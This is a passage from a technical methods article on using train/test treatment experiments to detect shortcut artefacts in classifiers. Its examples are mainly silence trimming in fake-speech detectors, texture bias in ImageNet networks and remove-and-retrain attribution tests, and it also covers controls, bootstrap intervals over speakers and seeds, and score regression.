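E(T,T) shows whether the treatment removed a cue the classifier needed, because the error stays high only when the remaining features can't make up for the loss. Training on treated data lowers the error both when the treated inputs were unfamiliar and when the original model relied too much on the removed cue. E(T,O), where only the training data is treated, is the most useful for telling these two cases apart. A model trained on rotated inputs is as badly prepared for ordinary inputs as the original model is for rotated ones, so E(T,O) is high. A model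 trained without the artefact has learned a cue that ordinary inputs also contain, so E(T,O) is low.

Measurements on real networks show similar contrasts. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved objects' shapes but made their textures useless for recognising them. They tested all four train and test combinations on ResNet-50 and BagNet-9, a version of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and so can't detect a whole shape. An error in the table means the correct category was not among the network's five best guesses.

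| Network | E(O,O) | E(O,T) | E(T,O) | E(T,T) | Recovered part | Lasting part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.1% | 83.6% | 17.4% | 21.0% | 62.6 | 13.9 | −72.9 |
| BagNet-9 | 30.0% | 98.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 8.6 | 60.0 | −67.7 |

The two models' test-only effects are similar, at 76.5 and 68.6 points, and so are their interactions, but ResNet-50 recovered most of its loss while BagNet-9 recovered very little. ResNet-50 resembles the case of excess reliance because it could learn to use shape instead of texture and then apply this to ordinary photographs. BagNet-9 resembles the case of a removed cue because it had no substitute for texture.

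A separate experiment supports this reading. Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22% matched the shape when the network was trained on ordinary photographs, and 81% when it was trained on restyled ones. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, later found that such networks learn to classify images with conflicting cues by shape at least as easily as by texture.

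### Other causes of the same results

The cells can show that a model lost a useful cue, but deciding whether that cue was an artefact takes evidence about the cue itself. The cells would be the same if the removed cue had been legitimate, because relabelling x₂ from "artefact" to "evidence of synthesis" would not change any number in the calculation. In the texture experiment, for example, texture can be a legitimate cue, since an elephant's skin is a good reason to call something an elephant.

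Rubio and colleagues note that filtering out a band of frequencies from test recordings may remove an artefact, but may also hide genuine traces of synthesis in that band. They consider changes to the non-speech parts of a recording a much cleaner test, because those parts contain few such traces. However, they added four seconds of silence or noise to the test recordings, much more than the training recordings contained, and did not retrain a model on similarly padded recordings. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because the input was unfamiliar.

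A high E(O,T) and a low E(T,O) can also occur together without any artefact. Suppose the treatment has a random strength, so that the treated training data range from almost untouched to heavily altered. A model trained on them only has to interpolate to classify original test data, which lie inside that range or close to its edge. A model trained on original data has been trained on only one end of the range and has to extrapolate to the rest, which is usually harder.

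The noise experiment by Sahidullah and colleagues fits this description. AASIST had an EER of 14.71% when only the test data were noisy, 3.50% when only the training data were noisy, and 4.05% when both were. The model may have relied too much on a cue that noise destroys. The results could also arise because the noise varied randomly in strength, so the noisy training data included nearly clean speech.

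Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple geometric example of such an asymmetry. Points are spread evenly over a square, with one label for the left half and another for the right, and a model must separate them with a straight line. A model trained on the whole square learns a nearly vertical boundary, which also works for points on a horizontal line across the middle. A model trained only on that horizontal line can learn where the labels change, but not how the boundary should tilt. A boundary tilted by 45 degrees through the centre would classify every training point correctly but misclassify a quarter of the square. The training data leaves the tilt undetermined, just as it did the weight of the constant artefact.

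A treatment may also leave a cue in place and only make it harder to see. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports results for networks trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise. At the strongest noise level, such a network correctly classified 54.0% of noisy photographs and 72.4% of clean ones, while a network trained on clean photographs correctly classified 75.9% of clean ones. Training on noise therefore lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only 3.5 points, although the noise itself caused a loss of 21.9 points that this training did not remove. A network that has learned to recognise a dog through heavy noise can usually recognise it without the noise, so we would expect a low E(T,O) here even if no shortcut was involved.

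Even a feature that carries no information about the label can produce the asymmetry. Hooker and colleagues created a dataset with 16 features that all shared a source of noise, and only four of them were informative. When they deleted uninformative features from the test data, a linear model trained on all 16 quickly lost accuracy, probably because it had used the uninformative features to cancel the noise. Retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were also missing. A model that had learned to ignore the uninformative features would do just as well on the original data, so E(O,T) would be the only high cell, even though the dataset contained no artefact.

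An experimenter can check for interpolation by treating every training recording at the same strength. For example, if the noise is always as strong as the speech, clean recordings lie well outside the training range. If E(T,O) then rises sharply, the earlier asymmetry was at least partly due to interpolation. If it stays low, interpolation is a less likely explanation, but the model may still have learned a cue that is easier to use without noise.

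## Choosing a treatment and checking what it changes

Trimming the silence from a recording also shortens it and makes it begin more abruptly, and if the threshold is too strict, it removes quiet speech as well. Most treatments have similar side effects. A treatment may weaken the suspected artefact, destroy some of the real signal and add traces of its own, and E(O,T) includes the effects of all three.

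Retraining removes most of the performance loss caused by the traces, but the four cells don't show whether the remaining loss comes from destroyed speech or from the removal of an artefact that had no substitute. An experimenter who suspects an artefact should therefore choose a treatment that damages little else, and then measure what it changed.

### Type, strength and replacement

Rubio and colleagues treated the ASVspoof test data by adding silence or noise at either end, removing bands of frequencies, adding noise throughout or changing the volume. When they removed everything below 2 kHz from both classes of the 2019 data, a weighted measure of misses and false alarms rose to between about 5 and 72 times its original value, depending on the detector. They concluded that this cut had destroyed genuine evidence of synthesis, because it worsened the performance of all five detectors,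 including one that added silence hardly affected. That is plausible, since much of the energy in speech lies below 2 kHz. But the detectors had overlapping training data, so they could all have been relying on the same shortcut in that band instead.

A treatment that is too weak may leave much of the artefact in place, and one that is too strong may destroy real signal. Fixing the strength avoids the averaging and interpolation described earlier, but it can leave a constant value that identifies the treated recordings. When Rubio and colleagues rescaled recordings to a target peak volume, they avoided this by drawing the target from a narrow range around 0.65 or 0.45. This precaution matters most when the treated data are used for training, because only then can a model learn to use the constant. Varying the strength also lets experimenters estimate how a detector's scores change with it,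 provided they log the value for each recording. Shim and colleagues did this by regressing the detector's scores on the known settings.

Removal usually leaves something in place of what it removes, and the substitute may be more unusual than the original. For instance, the samples in digital silence are all exactly zero, whereas a microphone always picks up some noise. *VeriSpoof* (2026) describes a fake-speech detector built on an audio language model. It reports that adding half a second of digital silence made 12.4% of the genuine recordings from ASVspoof 5, a later edition of the competition, look spoofed. Raising the volume until the loudest parts were clipped did the same to 15.6%. After the developers applied the same kinds of processing to both classes in training, error rates in these tests and a similar one with filtered speech fell to between 1.7% and 8.4%. *VeriSpoof* describes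 the original errors as shortcuts, but the improvement would also make sense if the processed recordings had simply been unlike the original training data.

Rubio and colleagues tested the effects of adding digital silence and of adding noise. For a detector trained on the untrimmed 2019 data, four seconds of digital silence at the start raised the cost to about 64 times its original value, and four seconds of noise raised it to about 66 times. The exact zeros in digital silence were therefore not the main problem for that detector.

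Replacing the suspected cue with ordinary values that have no connection to the label may be better. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), using artificial data they had generated themselves. They could therefore replace the chosen values with fresh draws from the original distribution, which avoided testing the model on values unlike those in training. With real recordings, the experimenter has to estimate the distribution. If the suspected cue is the length of silence, the experimenter could draw a duration for every recording from the same pool, whatever its label, and shorten or extend the silence to match. Any added background noise should also come from a shared pool, in case the silences of the two classes sound different.

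### Silence that survives trimming

Elabid and Arar checked how much silence was left after trimming their recordings. Their program divides a recording into short overlapping frames and removes frames from both ends until it reaches one that is loud enough. At a threshold of 40 dB, a frame counts as silent if its power is less than a ten-thousandth of the loudest frame's power. Lower thresholds are stricter, because louder frames also count as silent.

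| Threshold | Power below which a frame is silent, relative to the loudest frame | Median removed from genuine recordings | Median removed from fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1/10,000 | 1.17 s | 0.29 s |
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 1.56 s | 0.45 s |
| 15 dB | About 1/32 | 1.64 s | 0.51 s |

To find out whether trimming at 40 dB had removed the cue, Elabid and Arar trained a logistic regression classifier on only the durations of the silences at the beginning and end. On untrimmed recordings from the evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019, its EER was 18.82% when they counted anything more than 30 dB below the loudest frame as silent, and 23.40% with a limit of 40 dB. They then trimmed the recordings at 40 dB, measured the remaining silence and retrained the classifier. Its EER on the evaluation part was then 32.67%, 33.48% and 35.58% when they measured the remaining silence with limits of 15, 20 and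 30 dB, respectively.

These three figures are for recordings trimmed at 40 dB. A direct comparison is possible only with the 30 dB limit, where the EER rose from 18.82% to 35.58%. Since chance is 50%, the classifier kept a little under half of its advantage over guessing. A detector trained on the "trimmed" data could still have learned to use silence.

Some of the remaining silence was faint background sound, too loud for the program to remove at 40 dB but quiet enough to count as silence under a stricter definition. In other recordings, the program stopped trimming at a brief noise, such as a click, and kept the pause that followed. After trimming, 6.7% of genuine evaluation recordings and 3.0% of fakes began with more than 50 milliseconds of silence even by the 40 dB definition.

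Trimming also changed the cue in the second test set, In-the-Wild. Before trimming, classifiers trained on the silences in ASVspoof did no better than chance there, with EERs between 49% and 58%. After trimming at 40 dB, classifiers trained on the remaining silences had EERs between 33% and 46%. Trimming was meant to remove the shortcut, but it left a weaker version that also worked on In-the-Wild. If a detector does better on In-the-Wild after trimming, the remaining silences may be part of the reason.

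A stricter threshold may not solve the problem. At 15 dB, trimming removed a median of 54% of a genuine recording's duration. The additional audio removed begins at a point the 40 dB rule classified as sound. Elabid and Arar did not inspect this audio, but acknowledge that it may include breaths and weak speech sounds. They also did not measure the silence that remained at 20 and 15 dB, so we do not know how much of the artefact was left or how much speech was lost at these settings.

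### Fixed windows and padding

Many detectors accept only inputs of a fixed length, which can change the effect of a treatment. Elabid and Arar used the central four seconds of any longer recording. For an eight-second recording that begins with one second of silence, the central window runs from 2 to 6 seconds and contains no opening silence. Trimming the first second moves the window to 2.5 to 6.5 seconds of the original recording. The detector gets slightly different speech, but trimming has removed no silence from its input.

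Elabid and Arar divided the In-the-Wild recordings by length to check whether this shift explained their results. They looked at models that used layer 4 of WavLM, the pretrained speech network, and were trained on trimmed audio. Trimming the test recordings reduced the EER from 19.65% to 17.43% for recordings of up to four seconds, but only from 12.81% to 12.70% for longer ones, so the shift alone had hardly any effect.

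The order of adding and cutting audio matters too. The detectors that Rubio and colleagues tested take about four seconds of audio, the same length as the silence or noise they added. If they had added silence at the start and then kept only the first four seconds, no speech would have remained. They do not state the order, but one detector's cost fell slightly after the addition, so at least that detector must still have received some speech.

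When a recording is shorter than the required length, developers often pad it with zeros, and trimming increases the amount of padding. In a random sample of 500 training recordings, the median padding needed to reach four seconds was 0.85 seconds before trimming and 1.76 seconds after.

Padding the input with zeros changes the features that WavLM computes from the speech itself, because the model first rescales each of 512 channels using its mean and variance over the whole input, including the padding. Elabid and Arar measured this effect as the average absolute change in the features divided by their average absolute size. At layer 4, the change was 0.31 for original recordings and 0.44 for trimmed ones. An attention mask, which makes the later layers ignore the padding, reduced these figures to 0.15 and 0.34. Some of the change remained because the rescaling happens before the mask applies.

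Combining trimming with padding would alter speech features that trimming alone leaves untouched. Elabid and Arar avoided this by processing each recording at its own length. Padding was a weak shortcut, since a classifier that used only the amount of padding had an EER between 41.6% and 48.9% across the datasets.

### The dispute over retraining

Researchers have argued for years about whether to retrain an image classifier after a treatment. They disagree about this for the deletion test of attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to the classifier's decision.

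Hooker and colleagues objected that accuracy could fall either because the deleted pixels contained useful information or because the network had never been trained on images with so many pixels missing. They cited the random deletion described earlier, in which retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. Their proposed procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and the test images, replaces them with the average colour and trains a new network from scratch. ROAR therefore measures E(T,T) instead of E(O,T).

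As controls in ROAR, Hooker and colleagues compared each attribution method with a random choice of pixels and with a simple edge filter, neither of which depends on the network under study. By this standard, the basic attribution methods were no better than random choice. The team repeated the test with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, and trained five networks for each case.

They acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one whose decisions the attribution method was supposed to explain, and that the new network can compensate for a lost feature with another that carries the same information. A one-sided experiment therefore needs E(O,T) as well as E(T,T).

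Later critics found that a network can also learn from the pattern of deletion. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* credits a 2022 paper by Rong and colleagues with showing that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the category. This can happen when the region follows an object's outline. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives obelisks and sunglasses as examples, because their outlines remain recognisable and their real colour is often close to that of the mask.

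In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), the shape of a mask mattered much more than its colour. The researchers covered the people in photographs and measured how well a model could still predict their gender. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random example of one gender above a random example of the other, so chance is 50%. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the model scored 93.4% on the full images, 79.6% when a black mask followed each person's outline, and 70.8% when the mask was a rectangle. Using white instead of black changed the last two scores by about a point or less.

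Trimmed speech could have the same problem, because trimming removes more from genuine recordings than from fakes, and the remaining length might reveal the class. The padding-only classifier's weak results suggest that this was not a serious problem in Elabid and Arar's data, at least for length differences within the four-second window.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026) adds another objection, about how the deleted pixels are arranged. It compares two random treatments of bird photographs from the CUB-200 dataset. One deletes scattered pixels, and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. In both cases the network was retrained on treated photographs.

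| Share of area deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Deleting a rectangle covering 10% of the image did more damage than deleting scattered pixels covering half of it. A rectangle may remove the whole bird, while scattered deletion leaves neighbouring pixels from which the network can infer what is missing.

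This can unfairly improve an attribution method's score. Blurring a map of important pixels adds no information about the network, but it makes the selected pixels clump together, so deleting them does more damage. Blurring improved 76 of 81 scores under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, the alternative that Rong and colleagues designed to reduce leakage through the shape of the mask.

The paper also proves the point with an artificial example. Each input consists of two random bits, and the label is the first bit. One attribution method marks whichever bit a particular model treats as important. A second method always marks the first bit, whatever the model does. Although its output reveals nothing about the model, the second method gets a better ROAR score, because deleting the first bit always removes the information needed to predict the label.

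These objections concern the use of E(T,T) to rank explanations. A one-sided experiment can still use it to measure how much of a loss retraining can recover. But the objections imply that the lasting part of the loss depends on how the removed material is arranged as well as on how much is removed. So an experimenter can't show that one second of silence was especially important by comparing its removal with the removal of many tiny pieces that add up to a second.

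### The shape of an occlusion

Retraining cannot answer some questions, such as how well an existing model copes when part of an image is covered, because it produces a new model. In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) found that the usual test for this is biased.

Two imaginary models that distinguish cats from trucks show how a treatment can change more than intended. One recognises cats only by their ears, while the other uses the whole animal. Covering the ears should make the first model fail but not the second. But if the cover is a large rectangle, its straight edges may look like part of a truck, and both models may then fail. The second model still has enough information to recognise the cat, but the cover has added false evidence for a truck.

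To detect such false evidence, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett looked at which wrong answers became more common. If a treatment merely removes information, the additional errors should be spread over many categories. If it adds a misleading feature, they should be concentrated in one category, the same one each time the network is retrained from a different random start. The researchers calculated an index that combines how concentrated the increase in errors is with how large it is. For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, random noise gave an index of 0.09. Cutting the images into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffling the pieces gave 2.82, and most of the additional errors were "truck". When the researchers removed trucks from the dataset and retrained the networks, images covered by rectangles tended to be classified as "boat" instead.

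The bias can change the ranking of models. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained a network on pairs of images combined using one of three irregular masks, so that it would learn to cope with missing regions but remain sensitive to unfamiliar edges. When patterned patches covered 30% of each test image, its accuracy was 60.8%. A network trained on images blended without masks scored about the same, at 58.7%, while two networks trained with more varied masks scored much higher, at 76.6% and 78.0%.

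Marcu and Prügel-Bennett proposed another measure, which takes the gap between a model's accuracy on training images and on test images after both have been covered, and divides it by the same gap for the original images. They reason that a robust model should still do better on its training images than on test images when both are lightly covered. The first network scored 1.20, close to the 1.09 and 1.46 of the other networks trained with masks and well above the 0.57 of the network trained on blended images. They admit that there is no independent way to know the correct ranking, so these scores support their measure but don't prove it right.

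Their error analysis is easy to apply to fake-speech detection. There are only two classes, so the experimenter can count misses and false alarms separately at the original threshold. If almost all the new errors are genuine recordings classified as fake, the treatment may have added something that the detector associates with fakes, such as an abrupt start, or removed something that it associates with genuine speech, such as a long silence. The experimenter cannot tell which from the count alone.

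### Control treatments

To tell whether a classifier is reacting to the artefact or to a general loss of quality, the experimenter can apply a second treatment that changes the data as much as the first but leaves the artefact alone. For a watermark, the experimenter can simply add an equally strong signal that was not in the training data. If the detector reacts only to the watermark, a general loss of sound quality can't be the reason for its reaction.

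To control for the shorter duration when trimming silence, the experimenter can keep the silence and cut the same number of seconds of speech from the same recording. The cuts should be in one or two blocks near the ends, as in trimming, because the bird photographs show that scattered cuts would be a much milder treatment. If trimming raises the error far more than this control does, the shorter duration is probably not the cause. If the two raise it equally, the result is unclear, because the control removed speech that trimming would have kept. The control also makes silence a larger share of the recording, which may help a detector that relies on silence.

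Another useful control is a sham treatment, named after the sham operations in surgical trials. The experimenter puts recordings through every step of the processing but restores what the treatment would have removed. For example, a program can cut off the silence, put it back and save the file in the usual way. Any change in the error then comes from the processing, not from missing silence. Similarly, someone who edits JPEG images should compare them with images that were re-encoded but not edited. Restoring the silence also restores the recording's gradual start, so this sham can't test whether abrupt beginnings matter. The experimenter could test that by fading the speech in after trimming.

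Elabid and Arar compared padded with unpadded inputs, which is close to a sham treatment because both versions contained the same speech and silence. On In-the-Wild, padding changed the EER from 18.26% to 18.92% for a model trained and tested on original recordings, and from 15.12% to 14.00% for one trained and tested on trimmed recordings. Trimming only the test recordings at 40 dB changed the EER on that dataset by at most 1.11 points, no more than padding did for the model trained and tested on trimmed recordings. An effect of that size could easily have come from the processing, which a study without a check on padding could miss.

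A dose series repeats the treatment at several strengths, and Elabid and Arar's three thresholds form a short one. For the layers they tested at all three, the test-only loss on ASVspoof was 6.3 to 10.2 points at 40 dB, 10.6 to 18.0 at 20 dB and 11.2 to 19.1 at 15 dB. Both the loss and the amount of audio removed increased mostly between 40 and 20 dB. This pattern would be expected if the detectors relied on the silence that the mildest setting left in, but losing quiet speech could also produce it.

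A dose series is more informative if the experimenter measures the artefact at every step with a classifier that uses nothing else. Suppose this classifier's EER reaches 50% when silence is trimmed at 20 dB, but the detector's error keeps rising at 15 dB. The measured silence no longer predicts the class, so it can't explain the further rise, and lost speech becomes a likelier cause. If the classifier's EER is still 35%, as it was after trimming at 40 dB, trimming has only weakened the shortcut, and a small drop in the detector's performance does not show that it made no use of silence. The experimenter should measure silence by more than one definition, since the same trimmed recordings gave an EER of 32.67% by one definition and 35.58% by another.

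## Training, scoring and estimating uncertainty

The effects in a one-sided experiment are sometimes only a few percentage points, and chance can produce differences of that size. Error rates would change somewhat if the network had a different random initialization or the test set had different speakers. The experimenter therefore needs to repeat the training and estimate how much each result could vary.

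### Training and scoring the models

The experimenter makes every choice between models on the development set, which gets the same treatment as the training set. Elabid and Arar trained each classifier for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and measured its EER on the development set after epochs 1, 5, 10 and so on up to 50. They kept whichever of these 11 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) had the lowest EER. They also used the development set to pick the best layer of WavLM.

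Choosing a checkpoint by its test error would bias the comparison. Suppose all 11 checkpoints are equally good, and their measured errors differ only by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the lowest measured error will be about 0.8 points below the true error. If the experimenter picks the checkpoint by its error on untreated test data, E(O,O) will be too low by this amount but E(O,T) may not be, and the test-only effect will look too large. In earlier versions of their experiment, Elabid and Arar chose some configurations by test results. They still report those configurations but don't base any conclusion on them alone.

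The random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Elabid and Arar used five seeds for every configuration. The seed affects some detectors more than others. Jung and colleagues found that the EER of RawGAT-ST, an earlier detector, ranged from 1.19% to 2.06% across seeds. *GLAD* (2026) reports much greater variation for WaveSP, a detector whose EER had a standard deviation of 18.24 points on In-the-Wild.

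Changing the seed can reverse a ranking. In *Collapse, Not Invariance*, Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained a later version of AASIST with eight objectives and three seeds for each. One objective was almost identical to the standard one, so any large difference between the two was probably due to chance. With the first seed, its average EER over five test sets was 30.7%, against 34.9% for the standard objective. With the second seed it was 57.5%, the worst result of all 24 runs.

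In four of the 24 runs, the network collapsed and gave nearly the same output for every recording. These runs had EERs between 48% and 53%, which looked like ordinary poor performance. Lysikova and colleagues noticed the problem only because they measured how much the network's internal representation varied between recordings. In a one-sided experiment, a collapse during training on treated data would raise E(T,T), and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the treatment had destroyed the evidence.

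Every trained model then scores both versions of the test set. E(O,O) and E(O,T) come from the same network, so differences between training runs do not affect the comparison. The experimenter should calculate the EER for each seed and average the results, because pooling raw scores from several networks would mix different scales.

### Resampling speakers

The test set is a sample too, and other speakers might have been easier or harder to classify. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the existing one. For the evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019, Elabid and Arar's procedure works as follows:

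1. From the 67 speakers with genuine recordings, draw 67 with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Do the same for the 48 speakers with fakes. Each draw of a speaker brings in all of that speaker's recordings in that class.
2. On this resampled test set, compute the EER of every seed in both of the cells under comparison, and average over the seeds.
3. Subtract one cell from the other.
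4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 1,000 differences.

The bootstrap is paired because both cells use the same resampled speakers. A speaker who is hard to classify in one cell is usually hard to classify in the other, so much of the variation cancels in the difference between cells. In one configuration on In-the-Wild, E(O,O) was 20.99%, with an interval from 15.60% to 26.97%. An effect of a few points could not be detected by comparing two intervals this wide by eye, but the paired interval for the test-only effect ran from −1.73 to 1.23 points.

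Resampling individual files is simpler, but it gives intervals that are too narrow, because it treats recordings of the same voice as independent evidence. Suppose each speaker has m recordings, and the errors on any two of them have correlation ρ. At a fixed threshold, the variance of the error rate is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent recordings. The genuine evaluation recordings average about 110 per speaker. Even a correlation of 0.05 would multiply the variance by 6.45 and make the interval about 2.5 times as wide.

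Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, tested this by simulating two speech recognisers whose error rates differed by exactly 0.5 points. In one setting, the recordings came in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.2. A 95% interval should contain the true difference in about 95% of simulated datasets, but intervals based on individual recordings contained it in only 54.4%. Intervals based on whole blocks contained it in 94.7% and were about 2.6 times as wide, as the formula predicts. On real recordings, block intervals were about twice as wide for meetings and about 1.5 times as wide for conversations. The same problem occurs when tests of language models use repeated answers to one question, where the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one (*evalci*, 2026).

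Whether Elabid and Arar resampled files or speakers affected their conclusions. In all six configurations they examined most closely, trimming both the training and test data lowered the EER on In-the-Wild by 2.0 to 4.4 points. The intervals for all six reductions excluded zero when they resampled files, but only three did when they resampled speakers.

Even an interval based on resampling speakers leaves out some uncertainty, because every resample contains the same 13 attack types, which may matter more than the speakers. When Sahidullah and colleagues analysed the GMM detector's scores on untreated data, they estimated a variance of 8.57 between attack types and 0.10 between speakers. For AASIST, the estimates were 2.71 and 0.53. The interval therefore applies to new speakers and the same attacks, and a new synthesis method could give a result well outside it.

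### Seeds, speakers and multiple comparisons

Many papers give only the standard deviation over seeds, which can make a result look much more certain than it is. One of Elabid and Arar's configurations had an EER of 5.18% with a standard deviation over seeds of 0.02 points, but its speaker interval ran from 4.52% to 5.92%. All five seeds used the same test recordings, so an easy test set would have lowered the EER for every seed.

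Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found the same pattern in five tasks involving images, text and proteins. They varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. Resampling the data produced the most variance in the results, generally more than twice as much as changing the initial weights.

The opposite mistake is to resample speakers and ignore the seeds. Elabid and Arar averaged over their five seeds within each resample, so their intervals do not include seed variation. This hardly matters when the standard deviation across seeds is 0.02 points, but the interval would be meaningless with WaveSP's 18.24 points. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, solve this by drawing both seeds and test examples with replacement in every resample. In a speech experiment, the experimenter would draw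 seeds and speakers.

E(O,O) and E(O,T) come from the same models, so each resample should use the same seeds for both. When comparing models trained on different data, Sellam and colleagues pair them only if both were built from the same pretrained network, and otherwise draw the seeds independently. Independent draws are safer for comparing E(O,T) with E(T,T), since two networks with the same initial weights may develop quite differently on original and treated data.

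Resampling can't make up for having very few seeds. With three, the bootstrap underestimates the variance due to seeds by a third on average, and with five by a fifth. Their proof also covers only measures that are averages over test examples, such as accuracy. It doesn't cover the EER, though they expect the method to work more widely.

Testing many configurations also raises the chance of a false positive. Elabid and Arar measured each effect for 12 layers with two ways of summarising a layer's output, which makes 24 comparisons, and did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons. If all the true effects were zero and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one interval would exclude zero would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. On In-the-Wild, three of the 24 intervals for the test-only effect excluded zero, one with a fall in error and two with a rise, which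 is weak evidence of any effect. On ASVspoof, all 24 excluded zero, and even the smallest effect, 6.27 points, had an interval from 5.33 to 7.28, so an adjustment would be very unlikely to change the conclusion that there is an effect.

*Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (2022) uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, a common adjustment for multiple comparisons. The method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of 24 with 0.05/24, or about 0.002, the next with 0.05/23, and so on. With 1,000 resamples, a two-sided level of 0.002 leaves only about one resample in each tail, so an experimenter who plans to adjust for 24 comparisons should draw at least 10,000.

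### Errors at a fixed threshold

A treatment can make the two classes harder to tell apart, or it can move all the scores past the threshold without changing their order. The EER and the minimum tandem detection cost, both standard measures in the ASVspoof competitions, reflect only the first kind of damage. Both kinds matter in practice because an operator usually has to choose a threshold before the recordings arrive.

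The two-feature example with a removed cue shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the treatment sets the artefact to −1.73, its average in the negative class, instead of to zero. The original model's score, 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂, becomes

s = 0.5x₁ − 1.5.

The model's score has a mean of −1 for positive inputs and −2 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both classes. A threshold of −1.5 would still give an error of Φ(−1) = 15.87% in each class. At the old threshold of zero, the model misclassifies Φ(2) = 97.7% of the positives.

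| Value of the artefact after treatment | EER | Positives missed at the old threshold | Negatives accepted at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.87% | 15.87% | 15.87% |
| −1.73 | 15.87% | 97.7% | 0.003% |

Trimming silence could have this effect on a speech detector, because it makes genuine recordings resemble fakes in the one feature the detector may be using.

To measure the shift, the experimenter can set the threshold where the rates of misses and false alarms are equal on the development set, then apply it unchanged to the untreated and treated versions of the test set. The untreated version serves as a baseline, because new speakers and attacks may already have moved the scores. Reports should give the equal error rate (EER) and the rates of misses and false alarms at the fixed threshold. If only the fixed-threshold errors rise, a new threshold may be enough to repair the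 detector, provided the operator has some labelled recordings of the new kind. If the EER rises as well, a new threshold won't restore the lost accuracy.

### Modelling the scores

Error rates do not show which class moved. If the EER rises, genuine recordings may be getting lower scores, or fakes higher ones. Shim and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the scores themselves, and Sahidullah and colleagues used it again:

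sᵢ = μ + d·yᵢ + β_bon·Δ_bon,i + β_spf·Δ_spf,i + εᵢ.

- sᵢ is the detector's score for test recording i.
- μ is the mean score of spoofed speech when nothing is mismatched.
- yᵢ is 1 for bona fide speech and 0 for spoofed speech, so d is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes.
- Δ_bon,i is 1 if the test recording and the bona fide training recordings are in different conditions, and 0 if they are in the same condition. β_bon is the effect of this mismatch on the score.
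- Δ_spf,i and β_spf do the same for the spoofed training recordings.
- εᵢ is the residual, the variation that the other terms do not explain.

Both papers call this a linear mixed-effects model. Such models normally include random effects, which adjust for groups such as speakers. The only random term in this equation is the residual, so it is an ordinary linear regression. Sahidullah and colleagues added terms for speakers and attack types only when they analysed untreated data.

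Substituting the values of Δ for each code gives the predicted distance between the classes.

| Codes | Shift of bona fide scores | Shift of spoofed scores | Distance between the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000, 1111 | 0 | 0 | d |
| 0101, 1010 | β_spf | β_bon | d + β_spf − β_bon |
| 0110, 1001 | β_bon | β_spf | d + β_bon − β_spf |
| 1100, 0011 | β_bon + β_spf | β_bon + β_spf | d |

The model suits class-dependent treatment. If β_spf is greater than β_bon, the classes move apart when the planted cue stays on the same class and move closer together when it switches to the other class.

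In the model, one-sided treatment (the last row) shifts both classes equally, so the distance between them stays at d. With normal curves of equal width, the EER is Φ(−d/2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the residual, so it should not change. But when only the test data were noisy, the GMM detector's EER rose from 7.92% to 52.55%. Under the same assumptions, the distance between its classes must have fallen from about 2.8σ to slightly below zero.

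The fitting procedure could not have revealed this failure. Sahidullah and colleagues fitted the model to the untreated code and the four class-dependent codes in the table, and left out 1100 and 0011. They also standardised the scores within each configuration, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes any shift common to both classes, which is the only effect of one-sided treatment in the model. In the Gaussian example, standardising would remove the shift that made the classifier miss 97.7% of the positives.

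Standardisation also determines part of the result, because it gives every configuration a mean score of zero. Across the four class-dependent codes, each Δ equals 1 for exactly half of the recordings. A least-squares fit must then give β_bon + β_spf = 0. The published estimates have equal sizes and opposite signs because of the standardisation, so this pattern is not evidence about the detectors. With these estimates, the model predicts no shift and no loss of separation for one-sided treatment.

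A model of one-sided treatment therefore needs a term that lets the mismatch affect the two classes differently. The following extension is an inference from the equation and the measured losses, and neither paper fitted it:

sᵢ = μ + d·yᵢ + β_bon·Δ_bon,i + β_spf·Δ_spf,i + γ_te·yᵢ·m_te,i + γ_tr·yᵢ·m_tr,i + εᵢ.

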